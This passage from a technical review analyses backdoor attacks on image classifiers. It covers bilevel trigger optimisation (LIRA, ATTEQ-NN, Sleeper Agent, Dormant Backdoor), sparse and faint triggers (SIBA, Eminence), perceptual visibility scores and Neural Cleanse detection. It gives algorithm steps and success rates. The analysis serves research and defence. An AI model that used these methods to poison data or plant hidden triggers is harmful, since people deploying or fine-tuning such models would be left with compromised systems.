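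All six gradients are negative, so every method would raise *t* until it reached the norm limit, and all would end with the same trigger. The choice of method matters when the trigger has several values and the attacker must decide how to divide a limited change among them. Suppose the model has a second input that it originally ignores, so its weight starts at 0, and that the clean data hold this weight in place only a quarter as strongly. Training now minimises

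(*w*₁ − 0.2)² + 0.25*w*₂² + 4(*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ − 1)²

Let the trigger's L2 norm be at most 0.5. With the original model frozen, the gradient for the second input is always zero, so the attacker puts the whole trigger into the first input. After training, the output is 0.55, as before. Suppose the attacker instead starts by training the model on the trigger (0.4, 0.3), which gives weights of about 0.68 and 1.43. The gradient is now −0.41 for the first input and −0.86 for the second, so the attacker shifts the trigger towards the second. Repeating these two steps gives a trigger of about (0.08, 0.49) and an output of 0.80, almost the best possible. Including the response changes the gradients at the same starting point to −0.22 and −0.56, which point slightly more towards the second input. In this example, most of the improvement comes from using a trained model, and little comes from including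 the response.

In a deep network the response is hard to compute. Its formula is

d*w*\*/dδ = −(∂²G/∂*w*²)⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂*w*∂δ

In the one-weight model at *t* = 0.5 this is −0.8/4 = −0.2. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, ∂²G/∂*w*² is a matrix with more than 100 trillion entries. Some methods use such a matrix without writing it out, but they need many extra passes through the network. The alternative is to differentiate through every step of training, which requires a record of all those steps.

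### When the response matters

Whether an attacker needs the hypergradient depends partly on who trains the model. An attacker who controls training can choose the trigger and the weights together to minimise a single loss. When the weights minimise this loss for the current trigger, a small change in them has no first-order effect on it. ∂F/∂*w* is therefore zero, and so is the hypergradient term that accounts for how the weights respond to the trigger.

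Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, prove a version of this result with the two roles exchanged. If the change to the input is the best one for the current model, the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights is a valid direction for improving both together. The attacker can therefore improve the trigger and the model alternately without working out how one changes with the other.

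A victim who trains on poisoned data minimises their own training loss, which differs from the attacker's outer loss. The gradient of the outer loss therefore still includes the victim's response, as in the one-weight model. The same is true when the attacker hands over a finished model that the victim will later retrain.

### Freezing the model

The simplest approximation replaces *w*\*(δ) with the weights of a model that the attacker already has. Li and colleagues do this, finishing the trigger before they retrain the model. The retrained network therefore never influences the trigger, and the search amplifies the anchor neuron only before retraining. SIBA, a later attack, also computes its trigger on a frozen model.

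This needs only one search and one round of retraining. But the search finds only patterns that the original network responds to, so it misses those that the network doesn't yet respond to but could easily learn, like the second input in the example. Retraining may also change which neurons respond to the trigger, a problem that Pang and colleagues point out in the Trojaning attack. *PASTA* (2026), an attack on a different type of image network, similarly reports that a trigger fitted to the original model's attention does not suit the model that training produces.

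Frozen triggers can still work very well, as those of Li and colleagues did with 5% of the data poisoned. An attacker who can poison that much data and retrain the model can often make it learn a trigger that is far from optimal. A better approximation of the bilevel problem can help more when the trigger is small or the poisoning rate is low.

### Alternating between trigger and model

An attacker who controls training can alternate between updating the trigger for the current model and updating the model for the new trigger. Pang and colleagues developed this approach for adversarial examples and backdoors together. They first studied single images, where the attacker may change the image, the model or both. On a skin-lesion dataset, they allowed 20% of the image change that an adversarial attack alone would need, and 20% of the damage to other predictions that changing the model alone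 would cause. The model's confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when only the image was changed, about 0.4 when only the model was changed, and more than 0.8 when both were optimised together. They then applied the method to backdoors, starting from a Trojaning trigger and updating it along with the model.

#### LIRA

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, replace the single trigger with a generator, a second neural network that computes a different noise pattern for each image. If *g* is the generator, the triggered image is *x* + *g*(*x*), and no entry of *g*(*x*) may exceed ε in absolute value. Their formulation puts the classifier on the outer level and the generator on the inner one, the reverse of the problem above. The outer level chooses classifier weights θ that minimise

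αL(f_θ(*x*), *y*) + βL(f_θ(*x* + *g*(*x*)), target)

summed over the training images. Here L is the classification loss, f_θ is the classifier and *y* is the correct label. The inner level chooses the generator that minimises the second loss for the current classifier. Doan and colleagues set α and β to 0.5.

The generator affects the outer objective only through the loss that the inner level already minimises, so the two levels never conflict, and the problem is equivalent to choosing the classifier and the generator together. In principle, ignoring how the best generator changes with the classifier does not make the solution worse. The remaining difficulty is that the search may get stuck in a poor local solution.

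Doan and colleagues report that if the generator and the classifier change in quick succession, the backdoor loss can fall to almost zero early on, and the classifier then has trouble improving on clean images. They therefore keep two copies of the generator. One supplies the triggered images for training the classifier and stays fixed for a whole pass through the data. They train the other at every step, using a provisional update of the classifier, and it replaces the first at the end of the pass. After 50 passes they fix the generator and train only the classifier. Without this last stage, the classifier reached normal clean accuracy on handwritten digits but not on the other datasets.

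The attacker needs full access to the model and its training, and delivers the finished classifier to the victim. With ε = 0.005, LIRA had a success rate of 100%, to the nearest per cent, on all four datasets when every triggered image was to receive the same label. Clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary classifiers, at 94% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. In a harder version, where the target for each class is the next class in the list, the success rate was about the same as clean accuracy, at 94% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on Tiny ImageNet.

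When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.005 lets each value change by about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Doan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance for limits between 0.001 and 0.1. But 0.001 is only about a quarter of a step, so rounding to whole steps when saving the image would erase the change. A trigger that faint would work only if the attacker could feed unrounded values to the classifier.

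Forty people who knew how the attack worked looked at 25 traffic-sign images and their triggered versions. They judged 60.8% of the triggered images and 60.0% of the clean ones to be genuine, so they could not tell the two apart. The comparison with earlier attacks is weaker than it looks because the figures for patches, blended patterns and warping match those of Nguyen and Tran to the decimal, which suggests that they come from that study and its participants.

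These results do not isolate the benefit of optimising the generator and the classifier together. Doan and colleagues compare attack success with *WaNet*, whose hand-designed trigger already succeeded on 98% to 99% of images in the single-target setting. They neither train a classifier on noise from a generator fitted to a frozen model nor report how often the generated noise fools a classifier trained without the backdoor. Their later method, Wasserstein Backdoor, also hides the trigger's effect on the network's internal activations.

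#### ATTEQ-NN

*ATTEQ-NN* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies the alternating method from Pang and colleagues to a trigger that covers only a few pixels. The attacker also has the training data and controls training. A separate network estimates which pixels matter most for recognising the target class, and the trigger occupies the highest-ranked ones. The attacker then updates the trigger and the model in turn. The trigger's objective combines the loss for the target class with a penalty on the largest pixel change and a measure of structural similarity to the original image. (The printed formula adds the similarity score to a quantity that the attacker minimises, which would reward less similar images, so the sign is presumably a mistake.) In every second round, the attacker retrains the model on clean images only, to protect clean accuracy.

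ATTEQ-NN's advantage over earlier attacks was largest at low poisoning rates. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, it succeeded on 86.8% of images, compared with 12.3% for the Trojaning attack and 10.3% for BadNets. At 5%, the success rates were 97.3%, 97.1% and 93.9%, respectively. The attacks differ in several ways, including the choice of pixels, so these comparisons do not measure how much alternation contributed.

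### Simulating the victim's training

When someone else trains the model, the attacker cannot update it directly and has to predict the result of training, usually by training a surrogate model. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), the attacker trains a surrogate on poisoned data for a fixed number of steps, updates the trigger generator while holding the surrogate fixed, and repeats. Two attacks on networks that process graphs, *HeteroHBA* (2025) and *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), do the same. These attacks take account of training but leave out how the trained model would change if the trigger changed, which corresponds to the gradient of −0.99 in the one-weight example.

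In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) approximate the response by matching gradients. Their trigger is a fixed coloured patch that never appears in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to some correctly labelled training images, so that a network trained on them from scratch will misclassify images with the patch. Solving this exactly would require differentiating through the whole training procedure, which they call intractable. Instead, they compute two gradients with respect to the surrogate's weights, one for the training loss on the altered images and one for the attacker's loss on images with the patch. They then adjust the altered images until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so that each training step on those images should also reduce the attacker's loss.

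This alignment holds only near the weights at which the attacker computes it. Souri and colleagues therefore periodically retrain the surrogate on the altered images and continue from the new weights. The surrogate may still differ from the victim's model, so solving the inner problem more accurately for the surrogate does not guarantee that the attack will work on the victim. Images made with one ResNet-18 surrogate had a success rate of 85.3% against other ResNet-18 networks, but only 29.1% and 32.0% against two other architectures.

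#### Dormant Backdoor

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a pretrained model that others will fine-tune (train further on their own data). The trigger is meant to do nothing in the published model and start working after fine-tuning. Users often treat fine-tuning on clean data as a defence, because it can weaken a backdoor. The attacker controls the published weights and the trigger but has no access to the victim's data, and uses the public dataset ImageNet instead.

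For each batch of images, the attacker starts from the current weights θ and simulates *k* steps of ordinary training on clean ImageNet images. This gives predicted weights θ′. The attacker then adjusts θ and the trigger δ to minimise the sum of three terms:

- the loss of the model with weights θ′ on triggered images, measured against the target class
- 1.5 times the loss of the model with weights θ′ on clean images, measured against the correct labels
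- 15 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions of the original clean model and those of the model with weights θ.

The gradient for the published weights θ passes back through all *k* simulated steps, so it includes how fine-tuning changes the weights. The simulated training uses only clean images, so θ′ does not depend directly on the trigger δ, and the trigger's gradient has no such term.

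Li, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and limited each entry of the trigger to 10/255. The victim fine-tuned the model on 16 labelled images per class using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the attacker had only ImageNet and the victim used one of five other datasets, the trigger succeeded on at most 0.61% of images before fine-tuning and at least 99.1% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. In the same setting, a BadNets trigger succeeded on more than 91% of images before fine-tuning and 4.5% to 63.6% afterwards.

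The attack also worked with other ways of fine-tuning. On Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, the attack's success rate was 96.5% when the victim retrained all the weights and 94.1% with prompt tuning, which learns additional inputs and keeps the model's weights fixed. The backdoor therefore does not seem to depend on the victim's weights changing exactly as they did in the simulation.

It is less clear why the trigger does nothing before fine-tuning. The divergence term compares the two models only on images without the trigger, and no other term trains the published model to ignore it. Li, Wang and colleagues do not explain how these terms produce a success rate below 1%, and they do not give the number of simulated steps *k*. They use the first class of each victim's dataset as the target, without explaining how an attacker who does not know the victim's classes could target it.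 They also do not report the trigger's success on a clean model after the same fine-tuning, which would show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

A short simulation can also give a wrong estimate of the response. In the one-weight model, suppose the attacker starts from *w* = 0.2 with *t* = 0.5 and simulates gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. After one step the weight is 0.56, and it increases by 0.64 per unit of *t*. The fully trained weight would decrease by 0.2 per unit. The simulated response has the wrong sign until the eighth step. The early steps reflect how fast the model begins to learn the trigger, which can differ from how much it relies on the trigger in the end.

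### Comparisons on equal terms

None of these papers compares freezing, alternating and simulating for the same trigger and victim, but several compare a simpler version of their own method with a fuller one.

| Study | Simpler version | Fuller version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Trigger computed once | Trigger and model updated in turn | 55.6% → 81.3% |
| Souri and colleagues | Surrogate trained once | Surrogate retrained four times | 63.5% → 85.3% |
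| Li, Wang and colleagues | No simulated fine-tuning | Simulated fine-tuning | 94.3% → 99.5% after fine-tuning |

The figures from Gong and colleagues are for an opaque trigger of one pixel on CIFAR-10, with the pixel chosen in the same way in both versions. Updating the trigger and the model in turn raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of dataset and trigger size tested. With 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, the trigger computed once already succeeded 98.1% of the time, and updating in turn raised this only to 99.8%. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since the full attack took about 300 passes through the data to converge, compared with 70 to 125 for the earlier attacks.

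Pang and colleagues compared the original Trojaning attack with their alternating version, using the same trigger size and transparency and giving both attacks the original training data. The alternating version's success rate was 39 percentage points higher in one traffic-sign setting and 36 points higher in one CIFAR-10 setting. But the Trojaning trigger is optimised to excite a neuron, while the alternating one is optimised to directly lower the loss for the target class, so these differences don't measure the effect of freezing alone.

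The experiment by Souri and colleagues is better controlled because it varied only the number of times they retrained the surrogate and kept the number of steps spent on the altered images fixed. Two rounds of retraining gave a success rate of 70.7%, four gave 85.3% and eight gave 86.5%. The standard errors are about six points, so the gain from none to two is uncertain, but the gain from none to four is much larger than the error. On ImageNet, two rounds raised the success rate from 22% to 44%. This is good evidence that an outdated surrogate weakens an attack when the victim trains from scratch. The evidence covers only changes to the training images, though, because the patch stayed the same.

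In *Dormant Backdoor*, the simulation did more to keep the backdoor inactive before fine-tuning than to make it work afterwards. Without the simulation, the trigger already succeeded on 85.0% of Caltech101 images in the published model, compared with 0.28% for the full method.

None of these experiments measures what the response adds to a trigger's gradient. Measuring it would require comparing two searches with the same trained model, norm limit and number of steps, only one of which includes the response. Faint triggers seem a good choice for this test, because the response made up about a third of their hypergradient in the one-weight example.

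## How faint can a trigger be and still work?

Fainter triggers are harder for a network to learn. The lowest norm limit at which a trigger still works depends on the images and on how many of them the attacker poisons.

### Limits on one norm

Li and colleagues tested their neuron-exciting triggers on ResNet-18 networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs of the same size in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). With L2 triggers, the attack success rate was above 90% at every norm they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on GTSRB it exceeded 80% only at norms above 9. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of the original networks, which was 92.5% on CIFAR-10, 73.4% on CIFAR-100 and 95.3% on GTSRB.

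L0 triggers generally did better, and their success rate reached 100% on CIFAR-100 as the number of pixels grew. Networks also learned them faster, exceeding a 90% success rate after a few passes through the data, whereas L2 triggers needed more than ten. Li and colleagues add that people also find such concentrated triggers easier to spot.

The GTSRB threshold does not hold in every setting. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the GTSRB data and used a different network, with six convolutional layers. A trigger with an L2 norm of 1 then succeeded on 91.9% of images.

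The L∞ results are harder to interpret because the paper gives several incompatible ranges. The stated thresholds for ending the search are 0.11 to 0.15, but the main success rates are for norms above 0.6, and the visibility scores are for a norm of 0.1. The main evidence that L∞ triggers work therefore comes from much larger triggers than the evidence that they are hard to see. However, a trigger with a norm of 0.1 did succeed on 98.6% of images in the GTSRB experiment with 10% poisoning.

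The scale of all these norms is also unclear. In the comparison with the Trojaning patch, the L0 trigger has an L2 norm of 24.0. If it covered 25 pixels, like the L0 trigger in the accompanying activation test, its 75 values could give an L2 norm of at most √75 ≈ 8.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Programs often rescale pixel values before passing them to a network, and Li and colleagues may have measured their norms after this step. The scale matters when comparing papers. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, used the 0-to-1 scale and measured L2 norms of 2.84 for a BadNets patch and 4.92 for a blended-in picture on CIFAR-10, so a norm of 10 on that scale would be a far larger change than either.

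The size of the paper's hidden-text trigger is easier to establish. On a 32 × 32 colour image, 4,000 bits of text change any value by at most 3/255. If half of those bits already match the image's, the L2 norm of the change is about 0.23. As a control, Li and colleagues relabelled the same kind of traffic-sign images without hiding text in them. The apparent success rate was between 0% and 2.1%, compared with more than 92% with the text, so the network had learned to detect these tiny changes. But each of these backdoors worked on only one source class, and the attacker had to poison 4% of that class to reach a 96.6% success rate on CIFAR-10, and 22% to reach 95.1% on GTSRB.

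### Limiting the number of pixels and their change together

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, looked for a trigger that changes few pixels and changes each of them only slightly. Their attack, SIBA, assumes an attacker who can alter training data but has no control over training and doesn't know the victim's network. The attacker trains an ordinary surrogate model *f* and looks for the trigger *t* that minimises

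Σ L(*f*(*x* + *t*), target), with ‖*t*‖₀ ≤ *k* and ‖*t*‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the classification loss and the sum runs over the attacker's images. The search starts with an empty trigger and repeats these steps 200 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the trigger.
2. On every fifth round, select the *k* entries with the largest gradients in absolute value.
3. Move each entry by 0.2ε in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any entry that exceeds ε.
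4. Set all entries outside the selection to zero.

Steps 3 and 4 are projections, meaning each replaces a trigger that exceeds a limit with a nearby one that respects it. Alternating between them keeps the trigger within both limits. An entry that moves in the same direction for five rounds reaches ε, so the selected entries tend to change by the maximum allowed.

The linear neuron from earlier, with weights (3, −2, 1), shows why it matters which inputs the trigger changes. An attacker who may change two inputs by at most 1 each does best with (1, −1, 0), which raises the activation by 5. If the attacker has to use the second and third inputs, the best change is (0, −1, 1), which raises it by only 3. Random changes to two inputs may lower it.

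Choosing the largest gradients is always right in this linear case, but in a deep network the gradients change as the trigger grows. Gao and colleagues prove that their selection rule is optimal for a full-sized step from an empty trigger, but the proof does not cover later steps.

The tests of SIBA used ε = 8/255 and poisoned 1% of the training images. The trigger covered 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so its L2 norm was at most √300 × 8/255 ≈ 0.54. On 128 × 128 face photographs of 20 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, it covered 1,600 of 16,384 pixels. The tests compared SIBA with random noise under the same limits, and with a version that optimises how much each pixel changes but not which pixels change.

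| Dataset and network | Random noise | Strength optimised | Strength and position optimised (SIBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.87% | 88.49% | 97.60% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.48% | 66.44% | 91.22% |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 1.74% | 27.79% | 96.21% |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 4.63% | 41.68% | 96.37% |

Optimising the trigger's strength alone was nearly enough for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On the larger face images, where a random selection is more likely to miss important pixels, the choice of position accounted for most of the improvement. SIBA lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points in every case.

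The selected pixels lie mostly where the target class's main object tends to appear. With "airplane" as the target, they fall on the fuselage and wings. The trigger therefore seems to add faint features of the target class that the surrogate has already learned to recognise. It may work partly as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, but Gao and colleagues do not report its success rate on a network trained without poisoned data.

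SIBA also worked under tighter limits. On CIFAR-10, it kept a success rate above 90% with 50 pixels, while the version without position optimisation needed 150 pixels for a similar result and random noise needed 200. With 100 pixels, SIBA succeeded on more than 90% of images when ε was 4/255, while the other two triggers needed an ε three or four times as high. Gao and colleagues varied one limit at a time, so these results do not show that SIBA would work with both 50 pixels and an ε of 4/255.

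The attacker doesn't need a good copy of the victim's model. In tests with two ResNet and two VGG networks, SIBA remained effective when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures. It also worked when the surrogate was poorly trained. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the surrogate classified only 70.7% of clean images correctly, but its trigger succeeded on 97.1% of images. With 5% of the data, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 57.6% and the success rate to 65.4%. Apparently, a mediocre classifier can be used to choose which pixels to change, provided it has learned roughly what the target class looks like.

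### Fewer poisoned images or a fainter trigger

Random noise failed as a trigger in the SIBA comparison at a poisoning rate of 1%, but networks could learn it at higher rates. On CIFAR-10, SIBA's success rate exceeded 90% with 0.5% of the images poisoned, while the other two triggers needed three or four times as many poisoned images for a similar result. Optimising the trigger therefore reduced the number of images the attacker had to poison.

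*Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a random pattern over most of the image and poisoned 5% of the data. The pattern raises or lowers each value by the same amount, *m*. Its small blocks and symmetry help it survive blurring and flipping. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of images with *m* = 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and on 96.5% with *m* = 6. These figures are slightly inflated because they include images that already belong to the target class. With 2,500 poisoned images, the attack therefore worked without optimisation or a visible change.

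Such small changes can work because they add up. Suppose a detector multiplies each pixel value by +1 or −1, following the signs of the pattern, and adds the results. If the pattern changes *M* values by *m* each, it raises the sum by *mM*. The picture's own values mostly cancel because the signs are random, and their remaining contribution grows only in proportion to √*M*. So for a given reliability, the attacker can reduce *m* in proportion to 1/√*M*. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 × 32, so *m* could be one-seventh as large.

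The experiments do not show this reduction. On Belgian traffic signs at 224 × 224 pixels, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 90.7% with *m* = 2 and 98.6% with *m* = 3, so the trigger was no fainter than on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that a network has to learn the pattern from examples, and 5% of this smaller dataset is only 228 images. The calculation assumes a detector that already knows the pattern.

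#### A stronger trigger after training

The attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data and a stronger one on test images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports this for a clean-label attack whose pattern comes from a formula. With a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image and a training strength of 10/255, the trigger succeeded on 74.4% of test images. Using a strength of 15/255 at test time raised the success rate to 95.9%. How much of this success comes from the poisoned image depends on how often the same pattern would fool a clean model.

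A modest increase in the number of poisoned images can have a similar effect. In another setting in *Checkerboard*, with a training strength of 16/255, going from 460 to 520 poisoned images raised the success rate from 59.2% to 83.8%. With the trigger strengthened to 24/255 at test time, the same increase raised it from 74.2% to 98.1%. Gao and colleagues also found that strengthening SIBA's trigger after training made it more successful. A trigger strengthened this way is still faint in the training data but easier to notice in inputs to the working system.

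Poisoning more data can weaken what a model learns about the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses ridge regression, a linear model trained with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights. A larger share of poisoned examples can make the weights point more strongly in the trigger's direction when the trigger is weak, but less strongly when it is strong. In both cases, a larger share weakens the model's response to the features it needs for ordinary examples. Extra poisoned data therefore seems most useful to an attacker with a faint trigger. However, smaller weights may not lower the attack's success rate, because a strong trigger can produce the same output with a smaller weight, as in the one-weight model in the previous section.

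#### Five poisoned images

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents Eminence, an attack that reduces the number of poisoned images needed. It uses a surrogate model to find a pattern φ that brings triggered images of different classes close together in feature space. A few examples with the target label may then be enough for the network to assign the whole cluster to the target class.

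The Eminence attack poisoned 0.01% of the training data, or five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. When the surrogate model had the same architecture as the victim, the trigger's success rate against ResNet-18 was 99.4% if the poisoned images' labels were changed and 99.8% if they were left correct. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 39.1% with the same share of poisoned data. Eminence's lowest success rate across all the datasets and networks tested was 87.4%, including tests where the attacker did not know the victim's data or architecture.

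The low poisoning rate comes with a more visible trigger. The triggered image is a blend, (1 − α)*x* + αφ, and Feng and colleagues tested values of α from 0.05 to 0.2. The attack's success rate was modest at 0.05 and close to 100% at 0.2. Their L∞ limit applies to the pattern φ, but the image changes by α(φ − *x*). Even if φ is zero everywhere, α = 0.2 darkens a white pixel by 51 of the 255 steps, more than six times SIBA's limit. The norm limit therefore does not guarantee that triggered images will look almost unchanged, although the examples in the paper do.

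The theory behind Eminence concerns the region between two classes in feature space. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two classes, Feng and colleagues define an ambiguous band of points *z* that satisfy

|⟨*z* − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, μ₁ − μ₂⟩| ≤ *r*

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how far *z* lies from the midpoint in the direction from one average to the other. The number *r* sets the width of the band. Few ordinary images fall in this band, so few counteract the effect of a wrongly labelled example there.

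Their main theorem shows that the probability of a point in the band *not* receiving the target label falls exponentially with *k*, the number of relabelled examples in the band, while the drop in clean accuracy grows at most in proportion to the change in the weights. The proof assumes a linear final classifier and a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). It also assumes that the poisoned examples affect the weights independently and that each moves the boundary in the attacker's favour on average. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex, and examples that share a trigger are unlikely to act independently.

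Even with these assumptions, the theorem cannot account for the experiments. Let *a* be the average shift that one example causes and *b* the largest shift it could cause. The bound on the probability of failure is

exp(−*k a*² / 8*b*²)

Since *a* cannot exceed *b*, this is never smaller than exp(−*k*/8). For five examples, exp(−5/8) is about 0.54, so the theorem guarantees a success rate of 46% at best. Guaranteeing 95% would take at least 24 examples. The proof also requires the combined shift to be large enough to cross the band, and each example has less effect as the clean dataset grows, so the theorem gives no fixed number of images that is enough for every dataset size. The evidence that five images can be enough comes from the experiments.

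Another theorem is meant to show that the trigger moves images into the band. It assumes that all triggered images lie within a distance *R* of their common centre, and that this centre is within κ of halfway between every pair of classes. It concludes that every triggered image is within *R* + κ of halfway, which follows directly from the triangle inequality. The theorem assumes the important step, which is that the search puts the centre about halfway between the classes. The search objective depends only on how close together the triggered images are, so it would be just as low if they all landed on the average of a single class.

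### Does a small norm make a trigger invisible?

Norms ignore the picture underneath the trigger, so Li and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also report perceptual scores.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small blocks of two images *x* and *y*. With its usual settings, the score of a block is

[(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the two blocks, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which is high when the blocks get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all blocks, and it equals 1 for identical images.

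Suppose a trigger randomly moves each pixel up or down by eight steps without changing the average brightness. The SSIM constant C₂ is 58.5 for ordinary images. On a flat block, the SSIM score is 58.5/(64 + 58.5) ≈ 0.48. On a textured block with a variance of 1,600, the same noise gives (3,200 + 58.5)/(3,264 + 58.5) ≈ 0.98. The norm is the same in both cases, but SSIM is much lower on the flat block, where no texture hides the noise.

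The perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) first aligns the two images, as if correcting for a small change of viewpoint, and then computes SSIM. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and adds up the differences between their activations in several layers, using weights fitted to human judgements. Lower LPIPS values mean greater similarity, and identical images score 0.

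Li and colleagues used PASS and LPIPS to compare their triggers with a visible Trojaning patch. Each cell gives PASS followed by LPIPS.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning patch | 0.9610 / 0.0414 | 0.9543 / 0.0403 | 0.8920 / 0.0321 |
| L2 = 10 | 0.9980 / 0.0156 | 0.9972 / 0.0134 | 0.9911 / 0.0062 |
| L0 = 5 | 0.9908 / 0.0313 | 0.9897 / 0.0259 | 0.9614 / 0.0257 |
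| L∞ = 0.1 | 0.9900 / 0.0295 | 0.9685 / 0.0228 | 0.8904 / 0.0286 |

They conclude that their triggers score better than the patch on both measures. This is true of the L2 and L0 triggers, but on GTSRB the L∞ trigger has a slightly worse PASS score than the patch (0.8904 against 0.8920). This difference is too small to mean much by itself, but it does not support the claim that the L∞ trigger is harder to see. The score may be low because traffic signs have large plain areas, where SSIM penalises noise heavily.

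Other results in the same paper suggest that these scores are an imperfect guide to how visible a trigger is. On CIFAR-10, a single bright BadNets pixel scores 0.9916 on PASS and 0.0079 on LPIPS, better than the L∞ trigger on both measures. Averaging over the image favours a trigger that changes very little of it, even if the changed pixel is obvious. The hidden text scores far better than any of these triggers, with 0.9997 on PASS and 0.00014 on LPIPS.

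Gao and colleagues found LPIPS values below 0.001 on CIFAR-10 for both SIBA and a visible 3 × 3 checkerboard, so LPIPS did not distinguish them at that precision. SSIM did, with 0.993 for SIBA and 0.974 for the checkerboard. But the warped images of *WaNet* had an SSIM of 0.973, about the same as the checkerboard, although participants in Nguyen and Tran's test mistook warped images for genuine ones more than four times as often as they did images with patches. Scores also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.072 for an opaque BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, at least 70 times Gao and colleagues' value for the checkerboard, although the patches may have differed.

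Asking people whether they can see a trigger is more direct, but it takes many answers to show that they can't. Gao and colleagues showed each of 20 participants five sets of images, with four clean images and one containing SIBA's trigger in every set. Participants picked the image most likely to have been modified. They were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Gao and colleagues conclude that people can hardly detect the trigger.

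Participants made only 100 choices, of which 23 were correct. If the choices were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 16% to 32%. Someone who spots the trigger in 15% of sets and guesses in the rest would be right 32% of the time, so the result is compatible with participants never spotting the trigger and also with their spotting it in about 15% of sets. If they spotted it in 10% of sets, a test of this size would fail to distinguish this from guessing about half the time. The uncertainty is greater if some participants were much more observant than others, or if everyone saw the same five sets.

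The survey rules out a trigger that most people would notice. But a reviewer who spots only one poisoned image in twenty could still discover an attack that uses hundreds of them. A survey of this kind would need about 650 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small ability to spot poisoned images.

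## Can detectors find these triggers?

Software may still detect a trigger that people cannot see. Some detectors inspect a trained model before deployment, and others check each input while the model is running. The first kind usually needs only the model's weights and a few correctly labelled images. Most detectors of this kind use trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that makes the model assign images of every class to a single class.

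### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced trigger inversion. The method relies on a backdoor making the target class unusually easy to reach. If a 16-pixel sticker sends every image to the target class, the smallest change that does so covers at most 16 pixels. In a network without a backdoor, sending every image to one class normally takes a much larger change.

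The defender takes one class at a time as the candidate target and searches for two things. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size as the input. The mask *m* has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how much of the pattern shows there. An image *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

Where *m* is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where *m* is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Gradient descent then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

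L(*f*(*x*′), candidate class) + λ Σ*m*

over the defender's clean images. L is the classification loss of the network *f*, and Σ*m* is the L1 norm of the mask. The defender adjusts λ during the search so that the change still sends more than 99% of the images to the candidate class.

After repeating the search for every class, the defender compares the mask sizes. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. The factor 1.4826 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

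Suppose a network has seven classes, with masks of size 20, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95. The median size is 80. The distances from it are 60, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and their median is 10. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 60/14.8 ≈ 4, so Neural Cleanse flags it. The class with the next smallest mask has an index of 0.7.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four with BadNets patches and two that Liu and colleagues had made with their Trojaning attack. The highest anomaly index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in their clean versions. The search took 14.6 seconds per class for a network that recognises 1,283 people's faces, or 5.2 hours in total. Dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

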